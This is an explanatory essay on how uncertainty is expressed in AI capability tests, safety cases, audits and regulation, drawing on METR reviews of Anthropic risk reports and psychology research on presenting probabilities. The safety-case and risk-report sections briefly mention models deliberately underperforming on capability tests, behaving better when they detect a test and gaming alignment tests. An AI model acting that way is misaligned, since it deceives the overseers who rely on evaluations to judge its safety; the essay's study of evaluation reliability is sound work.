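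Sometimes a test cannot set an upper limit on a model's capabilities. In June 2026 METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to give a quick upper bound, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged it "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement may well be sound, but METR based it on the weaknesses it had observed, the trend from earlier models and a little information from Anthropic, rather than on a low score.

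### Uncertainty in system cards

Developers publish such results in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, includes a summary that METR drafted. Anthropic had the chance to edit the summary before METR approved it. METR writes that it is "uncertain" but thinks it "unlikely" that the model can fully automate AI research and development.

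Words may describe the uncertainty here better than an interval would. METR also called the model a substantial step above an earlier one on tasks with checkable answers, and based this mainly on one task and on what Anthropic had told it. An interval around the score on that task would have left out most of the uncertainty. But one reader may take "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 30%, and an official deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost may need to know which METR meant.

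When a card does give error bars, readers need to know whether they cover only the exact tasks in the test or similar tasks in general, a distinction the NIST report drew for benchmarks. Suppose an agent passes 60% of 1,824 attempts, eight at each of 228 tasks. If the evaluator treats all the attempts as independent, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points. If the tasks came from 80 equally large families, and all the attempts within each family had the same outcome, the margin for similar tasks in general would be about 11 points. The correct margin for a test like METR's is somewhere between the two, but readers who see only "60% ± 2" can't tell that the evaluator treated the attempts as independent.

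## Confidence levels in AI safety cases and audits

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Someone deciding whether to release an AI system needs such an argument as well as test results. Its writers divide the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that someone else can check. British nuclear operators have written safety cases for decades, and some AI developers now publish similar documents.

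"Confidence" in a safety case, unlike in a statistical test, usually means how strongly someone believes a claim, expressed as a probability. So 95% confidence in a safety case is the kind of number a minister wants, a probability that the claim is true, but it is based on someone's judgement.

### The risk in the claim and confidence in the claim

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the probability stated in a safety claim from the confidence that the claim deserves. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts that tomorrow will be sunny, and whose past forecasts of sun have been right 95% of the time. The 95% indicates how much confidence the forecast deserves and is not part of the forecast itself.

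Suppose a developer claims that the annual chance of a serious accident is one in ten million, and assessors are 99% confident in the argument for this claim. The other 1% covers everything that could be wrong with the argument, such as a faulty test or a danger nobody considered. If the argument is wrong, suppose the true risk is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then

0.99 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/99,000

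A reader who remembers only the first number underestimates the risk by a factor of about 100. This mistake is easy to make, though there is no well-known example of an official making it with an AI safety case.

| Confidence in the argument | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 99,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 909,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 5 million |

At 99% confidence in a safety argument, almost all of the overall risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Lowering the claimed risk from one in ten million to one in a billion would hardly change the total. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made the same point about calculations meant to show that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could not cause a global disaster. When a calculation gives a tiny probability, the chance of a mistake in the calculation may be much larger.

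The overall risk also depends on the risk if the argument is wrong, which is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. If that risk were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the overall risk would be about one in 9 million, close to the developer's claim.

Barrett and colleagues write that a developer can either make a very strong claim and accept lower confidence in it, or make a weaker claim that is easier to support. Suppose one developer claims a risk of one in ten million with 90% confidence, and another claims one in 10,000 with 99.9% confidence. If the risk is one in 1,000 whenever either argument is wrong, both systems have an overall risk of about one in 10,000. A buyer who compared only the claimed risks would think the first system was a thousand times safer.

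This calculation works only if the confidence is a degree of belief. A driverless car's record without a death can support an upper bound on its fatality rate at 99% confidence, but that 99% describes how often the method would give a correct bound over repeated tests. Using it in the formula would mean treating it as the probability that this particular bound is correct, which is the inversion error.

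### Seven components at 99.3% each

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence for part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The main claim was that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It rested on the claims that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks and that it posed no risk of new kinds of attack. This is an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question. A developer could use the laboratory trial of novices as evidence in a similar argument about biology.

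The part they analysed had seven components, all of which had to hold. They combined the confidence in each component in two ways, using a method for building safety cases called Assurance 2.0:

- The product method multiplies the confidence levels together. If each is 99.3%, the result is 0.993^7, or about 95.2%.
- The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts. Seven doubts of 0.7% make 4.9%, which leaves confidence of 95.1%.

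Each component therefore needed about 99.3% confidence for overall confidence to reach 95%. The two methods give nearly the same result when doubts are small, but their results differ more as doubts grow.

| Confidence in each of seven components | Overall confidence, product | Overall confidence, sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| 99% | 93.2% | 93% |
| 95% | 69.8% | 65% |
| 90% | 47.8% | 30% |

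An executive who saw seven components, each marked "90% confident", could easily assume that confidence in the whole argument should also be about 90%. The product method, which multiplies the confidence levels together, gives less than 50%. A full safety case has many more components, and one with 50 would need about 99.9% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

The product method assumes that the components are independent, so that a flaw in one does not make a flaw in another more likely. Adding the doubts does not require this assumption, because the chance that at least one component fails can never exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing. The sum gives the worst case, in which no two components ever fail together. With 90% confidence in each of seven components, the confidence that all seven hold could be anywhere from 30%, in that worst case, to 90%, if the components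 always fail together.

In practice, some doubts about an argument's components overlap. If a model deliberately did badly on tests of its abilities, every component that relied on those tests would fail at once. When an argument needs every component to hold and the doubts overlap in this way, multiplying the confidence in each component gives too low a figure for the whole argument.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that high confidence might be easier to reach when a developer offers several arguments for the same claim and needs only one of them to be right. Two independent arguments with a 10% chance of failure each would both fail only 1% of the time. But if they share a flaw, they could both fail as much as 10% of the time, and an assessor who assumed independence would be badly overconfident.

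### Where the percentages come from

It is hard to justify 99.3% confidence in a judgement about how people will misuse a new technology. An assessor whose judgements deserve that confidence is wrong about once in every 143 judgements. By the rule of three, showing an error rate that low at 95% confidence would take a record of about 430 such judgements without a mistake. Few people have a record like that on any subject, and assessors have little chance to build one on the dangers of new AI models.

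Barrett and colleagues share this doubt. They conjecture that developers would find such high confidence very hard to achieve, especially for claims about the future, and consider it an open question whether any practical method could reach the confidence that catastrophic risks require. They still recommend trying to estimate confidence, because developers must then find weak points and decide which to fix first. This seems a good reason to do the calculation, but not to treat the result as precise.

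Barrett and colleagues also propose making the estimates less dependent on one person by using the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. They gave the experts' roles to large language models, which lets an outsider repeat the process and inspect the reasoning.

A repeatable estimate can still be wrong. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight different set-ups. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups chose the same topic, but human coders had chosen a different one. The human coders may sometimes have been wrong, and sorting questions is unlike estimating probabilities. Still, the result is a reason not to count several set-ups of one model as several experts.

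Some industries avoid the problem by setting requirements for safety work instead of a numerical safety target. Barrett and colleagues give the example of DO-178C, an aircraft software standard that sets how rigorous the safety work must be for each level of risk. No equivalent standard exists for the most advanced AI models, so their developers have to decide how much work is enough.

### Arguments stated in words

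Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles a safety case, with numbered claims supported by smaller ones. Many of its headings express likelihood in words instead of percentages. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. That section's third claim is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely".

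Four smaller claims support this one. Two are that such misalignment is "unlikely", based on experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. The other two are that it is only "somewhat unlikely", based on experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble and on how Anthropic trained these models.

Whether the four lines of evidence add up to "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap. Suppose "unlikely" means 15%, "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and someone with no other information would start at 50%. If the four lines are independent, they lower the probability to about 0.6%, but if they all rest on the same underlying evidence, it falls only to about 15%. These percentages are illustrative, but a reader cannot tell from the wording of the four conclusions alone which case is closer to the truth.

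Anthropic lists among its limitations that models may detect tests more often than the company believes. If models behave better when they detect a test, several kinds of evidence could be misleading for the same reason.

Ratings in words can also hide a loss of confidence from decision-makers who see only the rating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, notes that the overall rating for misalignment rose from "very low" in the previous report to "low". It describes the rating for a different risk, AI that automates research, as "low" but held with "noticeably less conviction", because models had become too good for the best tests to measure.

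### Low risk and weak evidence

Outside reviewers have agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while criticising the arguments for them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report on behalf of METR, the evaluator behind the time-horizon chart, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

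The two judgements are compatible because a model may have bad aims and still be unable to cause a catastrophe. The reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

A report can add little in such a case, as a calculation with Bayes' theorem shows. Suppose reviewers are already 95% sure that the risk is low because the models have limited capabilities. They think a developer would produce a report this reassuring 90% of the time if the risk were low and 60% of the time if it were high. Reading the report then multiplies the odds of low risk by only 1.5 (90/60), which raises the reviewers' confidence from 95% to 96.6%. Someone who started at 50% and had no other evidence would rise to 60%.

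In this example, the 60% makes the report weak evidence, because the report would probably look reassuring even if the danger were real. Jurkovic and colleagues were similarly not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The trial of novices had the same weakness, since it would probably have missed a doubling in their success rate.

A headline such as "Independent evaluator agrees AI risk is low" would be true, but it could lead an official to think that the reviewers had endorsed the safeguards. This matters for later decisions because a low-risk conclusion based mainly on limited capabilities gets weaker with each more capable model, even if the company's methods stay the same.

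Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed only minor points after its comments. But when a company can veto publication, the public may never learn of a harsher review.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May about Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. The reviewers agreed with the conclusion but said they would probably have disagreed if they had had only the report's evidence. They were persuaded by evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

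Anthropic's evidence included a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter in a small survey. If 20 employees all answer "no" to a question, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar employees who would say "yes" is still about 14%. Even a unanimous survey would show only what employees believe about the model, which may differ from what it can do.

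A third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), used much more private information. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A company sets such a threshold to give itself time to act before the danger becomes serious, so a model can cross it while the risk is still low. Someone who took "low risk" to mean "below the threshold" would miss that warning.

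These reviews are good evidence that a correct conclusion can rest on a poor argument. They involve only one company and one evaluator, so they are little help in estimating how often this happens.

### What an assurance level measures

Readers who cannot assess an argument themselves may rely on an auditor. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. They use "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best.

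At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. AAL-2 gives auditors more private information and a wider view of the company, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for technical and organisational reasons.

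The assurance level (AAL) measures how thoroughly auditors examined a company, and a company can do badly in a thorough audit. A buyer might still assume that a company audited at AAL-2 is safer than one audited at AAL-1.

A system that passes an audit at a higher confidence level can be more likely to be unsafe than one that passes at a lower level, if more of the systems submitted to the stricter audit are unsafe. In the earlier example, four in five submitted systems were unsafe, and 18% of the systems that passed were unsafe even though the audit passed only 5% of unsafe systems. If a laxer audit passed 20% of unsafe systems and the same 90% of safe ones, but only one in five submitted systems was unsafe, about 5% of the systems that passed would be unsafe. These numbers are invented, but the proposal recommends stricter audits for the most advanced developers, whose systems may well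 be more dangerous.

Accountants similarly distinguish "reasonable assurance" from "limited assurance". An auditor who gives reasonable assurance does enough work to state a positive opinion, for example that a company's accounts are fairly presented. International auditing standards describe this as a high but not absolute level of assurance. An auditor who gives limited assurance does less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest a serious error. The standards attach no percentage to either term.

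Limited assurance is especially easy to read too much into. An auditor can write "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the safeguards fail" after months of trying to break them or after two days of reading documents. As with a trial that finds no significant effect, how reassuring this is depends on how likely the audit was to find a problem if there was one.

### The expectation gap

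For decades, accounting researchers have studied the audit expectation gap, which is the difference between what the public believes about audits and what auditors do. An audit opinion concerns whether a company's accounts are free of serious misstatements, and auditors check samples of transactions to form it. Some people think a clean opinion means that the auditor has looked for every fraud, or that the company is financially sound. But a company can publish accurate accounts that show it is close to bankruptcy.

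In a 1993 study, the accounting researcher Brenda Porter surveyed auditors and other groups in New Zealand about the gap between what the public expects of auditors and what it thinks they do. Porter attributed about half of the gap to duties that the public could reasonably expect of auditors but that the law and professional standards did not require, about a third to unreasonable expectations, and the rest to a belief that auditors did their existing duties badly. The split depends on which expectations a researcher counts as reasonable, but it suggests that teaching the public what audits mean would close only part of the gap.

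This research concerns company accounts, so it suggests that people may make the same mistake about AI audits but does not show that they do. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check whether a company's statements are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. An auditor could truthfully confirm that a company follows a weak policy, even if nobody in the industry knows how to make the system safe. People who heard that the company had passed would probably conclude that its AI was safe.

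AI audits also go out of date much faster than audits of a past year's accounts, because a developer can change a model the day after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically when an important assumption stops being true, which would help buyers more than a more precise confidence level.

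### Accuracy figures under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or policing, to declare each system's level of accuracy and the metric used to measure it in the instructions for use. Providers must also set metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them. As Yorke points out, the Act leaves important choices about metrics and thresholds to providers. Providers of many high-risk systems also assess their own compliance.

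This freedom is well justified because no single accuracy level would suit both a tool that sorts letters and one that screens job applicants. But a declared figure can then depend greatly on how the provider measured it. Yorke's test of GPT-4o shows how far apart such figures can be, although it was not an assessment under the Act. The table gives the share of answers that matched the human coders' topics. The first four rows use the same set-up and the same answers.

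| Questions included | Share matching the human coders |
|---|---|
| All questions | 69.6% |
| Only those on which all eight set-ups agreed | 79.0% |
| Only those on which the set-ups disagreed | about 40% |
| Only those where the model's score was at least 0.99 | 83.6% |
| Questions about public lands, all eight set-ups | 8% |

A provider that left out the disputed questions could raise its figure by more than nine percentage points without improving the system. A public body that used the system on every question would then get worse results than it expected. The results would be worst on questions about public lands. An overall accuracy rate, like marginal coverage, can hide a group of questions that the system nearly always gets wrong.

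The choice of set-up also affected the answers. Accuracy across the eight set-ups ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but their answers differed on 24.3% of the questions. Two departments could therefore buy systems with the same declared accuracy and get different answers about the same case.

The EU AI Act requires instructions for use to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people. Providers must also give regulators technical documents about their test data and methods. But the Act does not require providers to state a confidence interval with the declared accuracy, so a buyer may be unable to tell whether a figure of 95% comes from 20 test cases or 20,000.

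British guidance for public bodies has a similar gap. Yorke found that the UK government's AI Playbook asks for objective measures but sets no common threshold, while a separate testing framework gives an example threshold of more than 80% of sampled outputs judged acceptable by reviewers. Such a threshold means little without a sample size. If reviewers approve 17 of 20 outputs, the observed rate is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%. A system with a true rate of only 70% would pass this 20-output test about one time in nine. With 850 approvals out of 1,000, the interval would run from about 83% to 87%, which would support a claim that the system meets the threshold.

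### Numerical limits on risk

Some researchers want limits on the risk itself. In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung described a possible limit under which an AI system must not raise the probability of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a given number of percentage points. They left the amounts blank. Barrett and colleagues also use blanks in their example of a probabilistic claim, which limits the chance of harm above a certain number of dollars or lives.

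A limit of this kind is more precise than the word "low" because it specifies the event and the largest acceptable probability, but it doesn't specify how confident a developer must be that the system meets it. If a regulator set a limit of one in a million without a required confidence level, the developer with 90% confidence in a risk of one in ten million could claim to comply, although the overall risk was about one in 10,000. The regulator could prevent this by applying the limit to the overall risk, including the chance that the safety argument is wrong. Developers would then have to defend their estimate of that chance, which Barrett and colleagues found so difficult to estimate.

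Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates are unreliable. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on the thresholds. For example, a threshold might require extra safeguards once an AI agent can complete a certain kind of cyberattack. Testers can check for that capability more directly than they can estimate the chance of a disaster, but the company must still judge how much risk the capability poses, and may judge wrongly.

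Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for outsiders to verify such claims. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report alignment tests, but their models may only have learned to do well on them. This is a strong objection to treating a numerical limit as something an auditor can verify today. It is a weaker objection to publishing estimates, because others can find mistakes more easily when a developer has to give a number, a confidence level and its reasons.

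## Experiments on clearer ways to present the numbers

A developer that publishes a number, a confidence level and its reasons still has to choose how to present them. Since the 1990s psychologists have compared many formats, mostly with invented medical problems. They usually tested students, doctors or paid online workers. None of the experiments described here used a claim about AI safety.

### Counts from one population

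Natural frequencies replace percentages with counts of cases from one population, such as "10 of 2,077 alerts were false". *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* describes them as one of the most tested ways to help people apply Bayes' theorem.

The table of audit results near the start uses this format. When one in five of the 1,000 submitted systems was unsafe, 10 unsafe systems and 720 safe ones passed, so 10 of the 730 systems that passed were unsafe. A reader who has only the base rate and the audit's pass rates must multiply 20% by 5% and 80% by 90%, then divide the first product by their sum.

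Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, tested whether people reason better with counts than with percentages. Their subjects were 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student solved 15 problems twice, in sessions a week apart, once with percentages and once with counts. An answer was marked correct only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method. Students answered correctly 16% of the time with percentages and 46% with counts. When the figures were already combined, so that a single division was enough, they answered correctly 28% of the time with percentages and 50% with counts.

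Gigerenzer and Hoffrage attribute the result mainly to simpler arithmetic. Counts require fewer steps, and those steps use whole numbers. The reader needs only the 10 and the 720, because those counts already reflect the base rate, meaning how many systems were unsafe and how many were safe to begin with. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also make an evolutionary argument, that people learned from counting events long before anyone invented percentages. Other psychologists think counts help because they make it easier to see one group as part of another. Developers can use the format whichever explanation is right.

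Rewriting "5%" as "5 in 100" is not enough. In "5 in 100 unsafe systems pass, and 90 in 100 safe ones pass", each hundred is a separate population, so the reader still has to account for the base rate. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage predicted that such figures would help no more than percentages.

The students' most common mistake was to calculate the share of all cases that had both features. In the audit, that would be 10 systems in 1,000, or 1%, which happens to be close to the right answer. If four in five submissions are unsafe, the same mistake gives 4% when the right answer is 18%. The next most common mistake was the inversion error.

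### How much counts help

In 2017 the psychologists McDowell and Jacobs combined the results of 35 articles in a meta-analysis. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, summarise its main finding: 4% of answers were correct when problems used probabilities, and 24% when they used natural frequencies. These are estimates for a plain textbook problem with no picture or other help, with 95% intervals of 1% to 14% for probabilities and 13% to 40% for natural frequencies.

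The share of correct answers ranged across experiments from 1% to 81% with probabilities and from 2% to 90% with natural frequencies. The evidence that natural frequencies help is strong, but because results varied so much, a developer cannot use the 24% to predict how many readers of a safety report would understand it.

Presenting probabilities as counts also helps professionals and students training for professions. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports that medical students' share of correct answers rose from 7% to 45%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that 46% of physicians' answers were correct when they had counts. Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2003) asked participants to interpret a DNA match, a problem much like the one a police officer faces when a camera raises an alert. In McDowell and Jacobs's data, the share of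 correct answers in that study rose from 1% to 40% among law students and from 11% to 74% among legal professionals.

Researchers disagree about whether people who are bad with numbers gain much from counts. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave a questionnaire to 342 college students and found that counts mainly helped those who scored high in numeracy. McDowell and Jacobs pooled several studies that measured numeracy and estimated that counts raised the share of correct answers from 4% to 26% among the less numerate and from 15% to 51% among the more numerate. The estimates for the less numerate are very imprecise, but they suggest that counts can help this group too.

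Effort also seems to matter. McDowell and Jacobs estimated that 41% of people given counts answered correctly without an incentive, and 64% did when their pay depended on the answer. An official making a real decision may therefore do better than an unpaid student, but may also have less time.

### Why most people still fail

Weber and colleagues wanted to know what people do wrong when they fail to solve problems stated in counts. They tested 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of whom were training to teach mathematics. Each student solved one problem with probabilities and one with counts, and wrote down their calculations. In 49% of the problems with counts, the students converted the counts into probabilities. They did the reverse in only 18% of the problems with probabilities.

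| Format of the problem | Format the student calculated in | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Counts | 61% |
| Probabilities | Counts | 53% |
| Probabilities | Probabilities | 13% |
| Counts | Probabilities | 9% |

Whether students got the right answer depended far more on the format they calculated in than on the format of the problem. Weber and colleagues think students calculate with probabilities out of habit, because schools drill them in probabilities. Some students may also doubt that counting is proper mathematics. Since students chose their own method, those who used counts might have done better because they were stronger students. But students on the most demanding mathematics course, who got far more answers right, were no more likely than the rest to calculate with counts, which makes this explanation less convincing.

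All of these experiments test whether people can work out an answer from its parts, but a safety report can state the answer. An auditor who knows the base rate can write, "Of every 730 systems that pass, about 10 are unsafe." Readers don't have to calculate anything, so low scores on textbook problems are no reason to expect them to misunderstand that sentence. The 24% figure is more relevant when a report gives only the parts, as most do.

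### Trees, icon arrays and training

A tree diagram shows how a population splits into groups. For the audit, 1,000 systems would branch into 200 unsafe and 800 safe ones, and each group would branch into passes and fails. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, Binder, Krauss and colleagues (2021) gave 111 medical students four diagnostic problems each, one in each of four formats. The trees replaced the text instead of accompanying it.

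| Format | Correct answers | Median time for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in text | 6% | 9 min 59 s |
| Probabilities on a tree | 22% | 5 min 47 s |
| Counts in text | 42% | 4 min 13 s |
| Counts on a tree | 60% | 2 min 55 s |

The time in the first row is rough because it comes from only about seven correct answers. But the tree with counts was both the most accurate format and the fastest, and speed matters for people who read many reports. Even with this format, four in ten answers were wrong, although the students had a pocket calculator and no time limit.

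McDowell and Jacobs found that visual aids of all kinds raised the share of correct answers by about 22 or 23 percentage points, whether the numbers were given as probabilities or as counts. By their estimates, probabilities with a picture work about as well as counts without one, and counts with a picture work best.

An icon array is a grid of small symbols, one for each case, with some coloured. A grid of 1,000 squares with 10 in red shows a failure rate of 1%. Weber and colleagues list icon arrays among the pictures that have improved people's answers, but note that a study by Micallef and colleagues is an exception. Icon arrays are impractical for the many AI safety claims that concern rates of one in a million or lower, because nobody can take in a grid with a million squares.

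Short training can have a large effect. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a test that asked 160 gynaecologists how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. Given conditional probabilities, only 21% picked the correct answer from four options, slightly fewer than would be expected from guessing. After they learned to translate the probabilities into natural frequencies, 87% were correct.

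Seeing the problem a second time may account for part of that rise, but probably not most of it. By contrast, most of the Israeli students who read an article about common misreadings of significance tests went on to make them. Unlike the gynaecologists, those students had not learned a method they could apply, only that a mistake existed. For officials who regularly receive error rates, an hour of practice in turning them into counts may help more than a page of warnings.

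### Error bars that make small effects look large

Natural frequencies are most useful for yes-or-no results. For measured scores, reports usually show an average with an error bar marking its confidence interval. Readers can misunderstand these bars even if they know what 95% confidence means, because an interval for an average shows little about how much individual cases vary.

Suppose an evaluator scores runs of an AI agent for safety, from 0 to 100. The old version averages 70 and the new one averages 72, and for both versions the scores of individual runs have a standard deviation of 10. After 2,500 runs of each, the evaluator has these ranges:

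| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 69.6 to 70.4 | 71.6 to 72.4 |
| Range that contains about 95% of individual runs | 50 to 90 | 52 to 92 |

If someone picked one run of each version at random, the new version would have the higher score only about 56% of the time. A chart of the confidence intervals would still make the new version look clearly superior, because the intervals are well apart. More testing would narrow the intervals further without changing the 56%.

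A prediction interval is a range for individual outcomes. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) compared prediction intervals with confidence intervals in the first of its two experiments. People who saw confidence intervals overestimated how much a treatment helped and were willing to pay more for it than people who saw prediction intervals.

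The second experiment compared ways to correct this. Stretching the chart's axis to cover the whole range of individual outcomes, which makes the gap between the averages look small, reduced people's errors. Prediction intervals and animated charts called hypothetical outcome plots reduced them more. Each frame of a hypothetical outcome plot shows one possible outcome for each option, so viewers can see how often one beats the other. For the two agents, the new version would be ahead in about 56 of every 100 frames.

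Experts make the same mistake. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomised experiments in which people saw the same scientific findings charted in different ways. The participants included medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Those who saw only the uncertainty about the average tended to overestimate the effect of a treatment, while charts that also showed how much individual outcomes varied gave a more accurate impression. Officials therefore cannot count on their technical advisers to notice the problem.

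Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, tested four chart designs with online workers, including intervals and animated outcomes, each with and without a mark for the average. The designs that led to the least biased estimates of an effect did not lead to the best decisions. Adding the average made people's estimates and decisions slightly worse, which suggests that they paid less attention to the uncertainty.

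For safety, the best display may be the share of dangerous runs rather than either kind of interval. If a score below 50 means that the agent did something dangerous, and the scores follow a bell curve, that share falls from about 2.3% with the old version to 1.4% with the new one. Readers could easily miss this reduction of almost 40% in the overlapping prediction intervals. The evaluator should report the two shares, preferably as counts of about 23 dangerous runs in 1,000 before the update and 14 after it.

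### Words and numbers

Anthropic's risk report and METR's summary for a system card express likelihood in words such as "very unlikely". Climate scientists have used such words for longer, and psychologists have tested how the public interprets them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%.

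In 2014 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues published a study of how people in 24 countries, speaking 17 languages, interpreted sentences from the IPCC's reports. Participants tended to give probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could consult its definitions. When the sentences included the numerical range beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", participants' answers were closer to the official meanings and they distinguished better between the terms. The pattern was much the same across countries and languages.

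If people read AI reports the same way, they would take "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the company intended, and they would worry too much. A bigger problem is that "very unlikely" can describe both a 5% risk and a risk of one in 100,000. For a catastrophe, that difference could decide whether a government allows a model's release. Adding a numerical range would fix this, but only if the company has one in mind and can defend it.

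Chatbots may add to the confusion if officials use them to summarise reports. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) compares the percentages that people and language models attach to words such as "likely". The two largely agree on extremes like "impossible" but differ on hedging words. A model might use "likely" for a probability of 80%, while a human reader takes it to mean about 65%. The models' percentages also often changed when the prompt was in Chinese instead of English. An official who needs a probability should therefore look up the figure in the original report.

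Microsoft warns in its design guidance for AI products that overly precise figures may give users inflated expectations, and it recommends rounded numbers or ranges for systems that make mistakes. This is design advice rather than an experimental result, but the arithmetic supports it. A system that succeeds in 283 of 300 tests has a success rate of 94.33%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 91% to 96%. The decimals suggest a precision that 300 tests cannot provide. A range is better than rounding alone, because a reader who sees "about 94%" cannot tell whether the true figure could be 91%.

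### Whether stating uncertainty lowers trust

Companies and officials may hesitate to publish ranges because they fear that people will stop believing them. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether this happens in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of which ran on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about topics such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty.

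People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. It fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, such as a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower. A numerical range reduced trust little or not at all, which is another reason to give numbers. One possible explanation is that readers can't tell from a vague caution how wrong the figure might be, as they can from a range, so they imagine the worst.

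Price and Stone found in 2004 that people preferred an overconfident financial adviser to a more moderate one. Later experiments by Gaertig and Simmons suggested that people do not dislike uncertain advice in itself, but an honest AI developer could still lose a contract to a rival that claims to be certain. A regulator can reduce that risk by requiring every developer to report a range.

A small loss of trust is not necessarily bad. If a company has only weak evidence that its model is safe, readers who see a wide interval ought to trust the claim less. The experiments measured how much people trusted a figure, not whether that much trust was justified.

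### One sentence, rewritten three ways

Suppose a model card, a short document about a model's tests and limits, contains the line "No failures in 300 tests, 95% confidence." By the rule of three, this line supports an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. A reader could wrongly take it to mean that the system is 95% likely to be safe, that it works 95% of the time, or that it never fails.

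If the tests were harmful requests to a chatbot, the developer could express the result as a frequency:

> The chatbot refused all 300 harmful requests in our test. Out of every 100 chatbots that comply with 1% of such requests, about 5 would also refuse all 300.

This wording makes it hard to believe that a clean record means no risk, and it ties the 5% to how often the test misses a problem. But a careless reader could still conclude that this chatbot has a 5% chance of being one of the bad ones. The sentence leaves out how many chatbots comply with 1% of requests, so it is not a full set of natural frequencies.

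A second version gives the bound and its conditions:

> We sent version 2.1 of the chatbot 300 harmful requests in English, drawn at random from our pool of 20,000, with one attempt at each. We ran this test once, and the chatbot refused every request. Our 95% upper bound on its compliance rate for this pool is 1%. The bound does not apply to other languages, repeated attempts or later versions.

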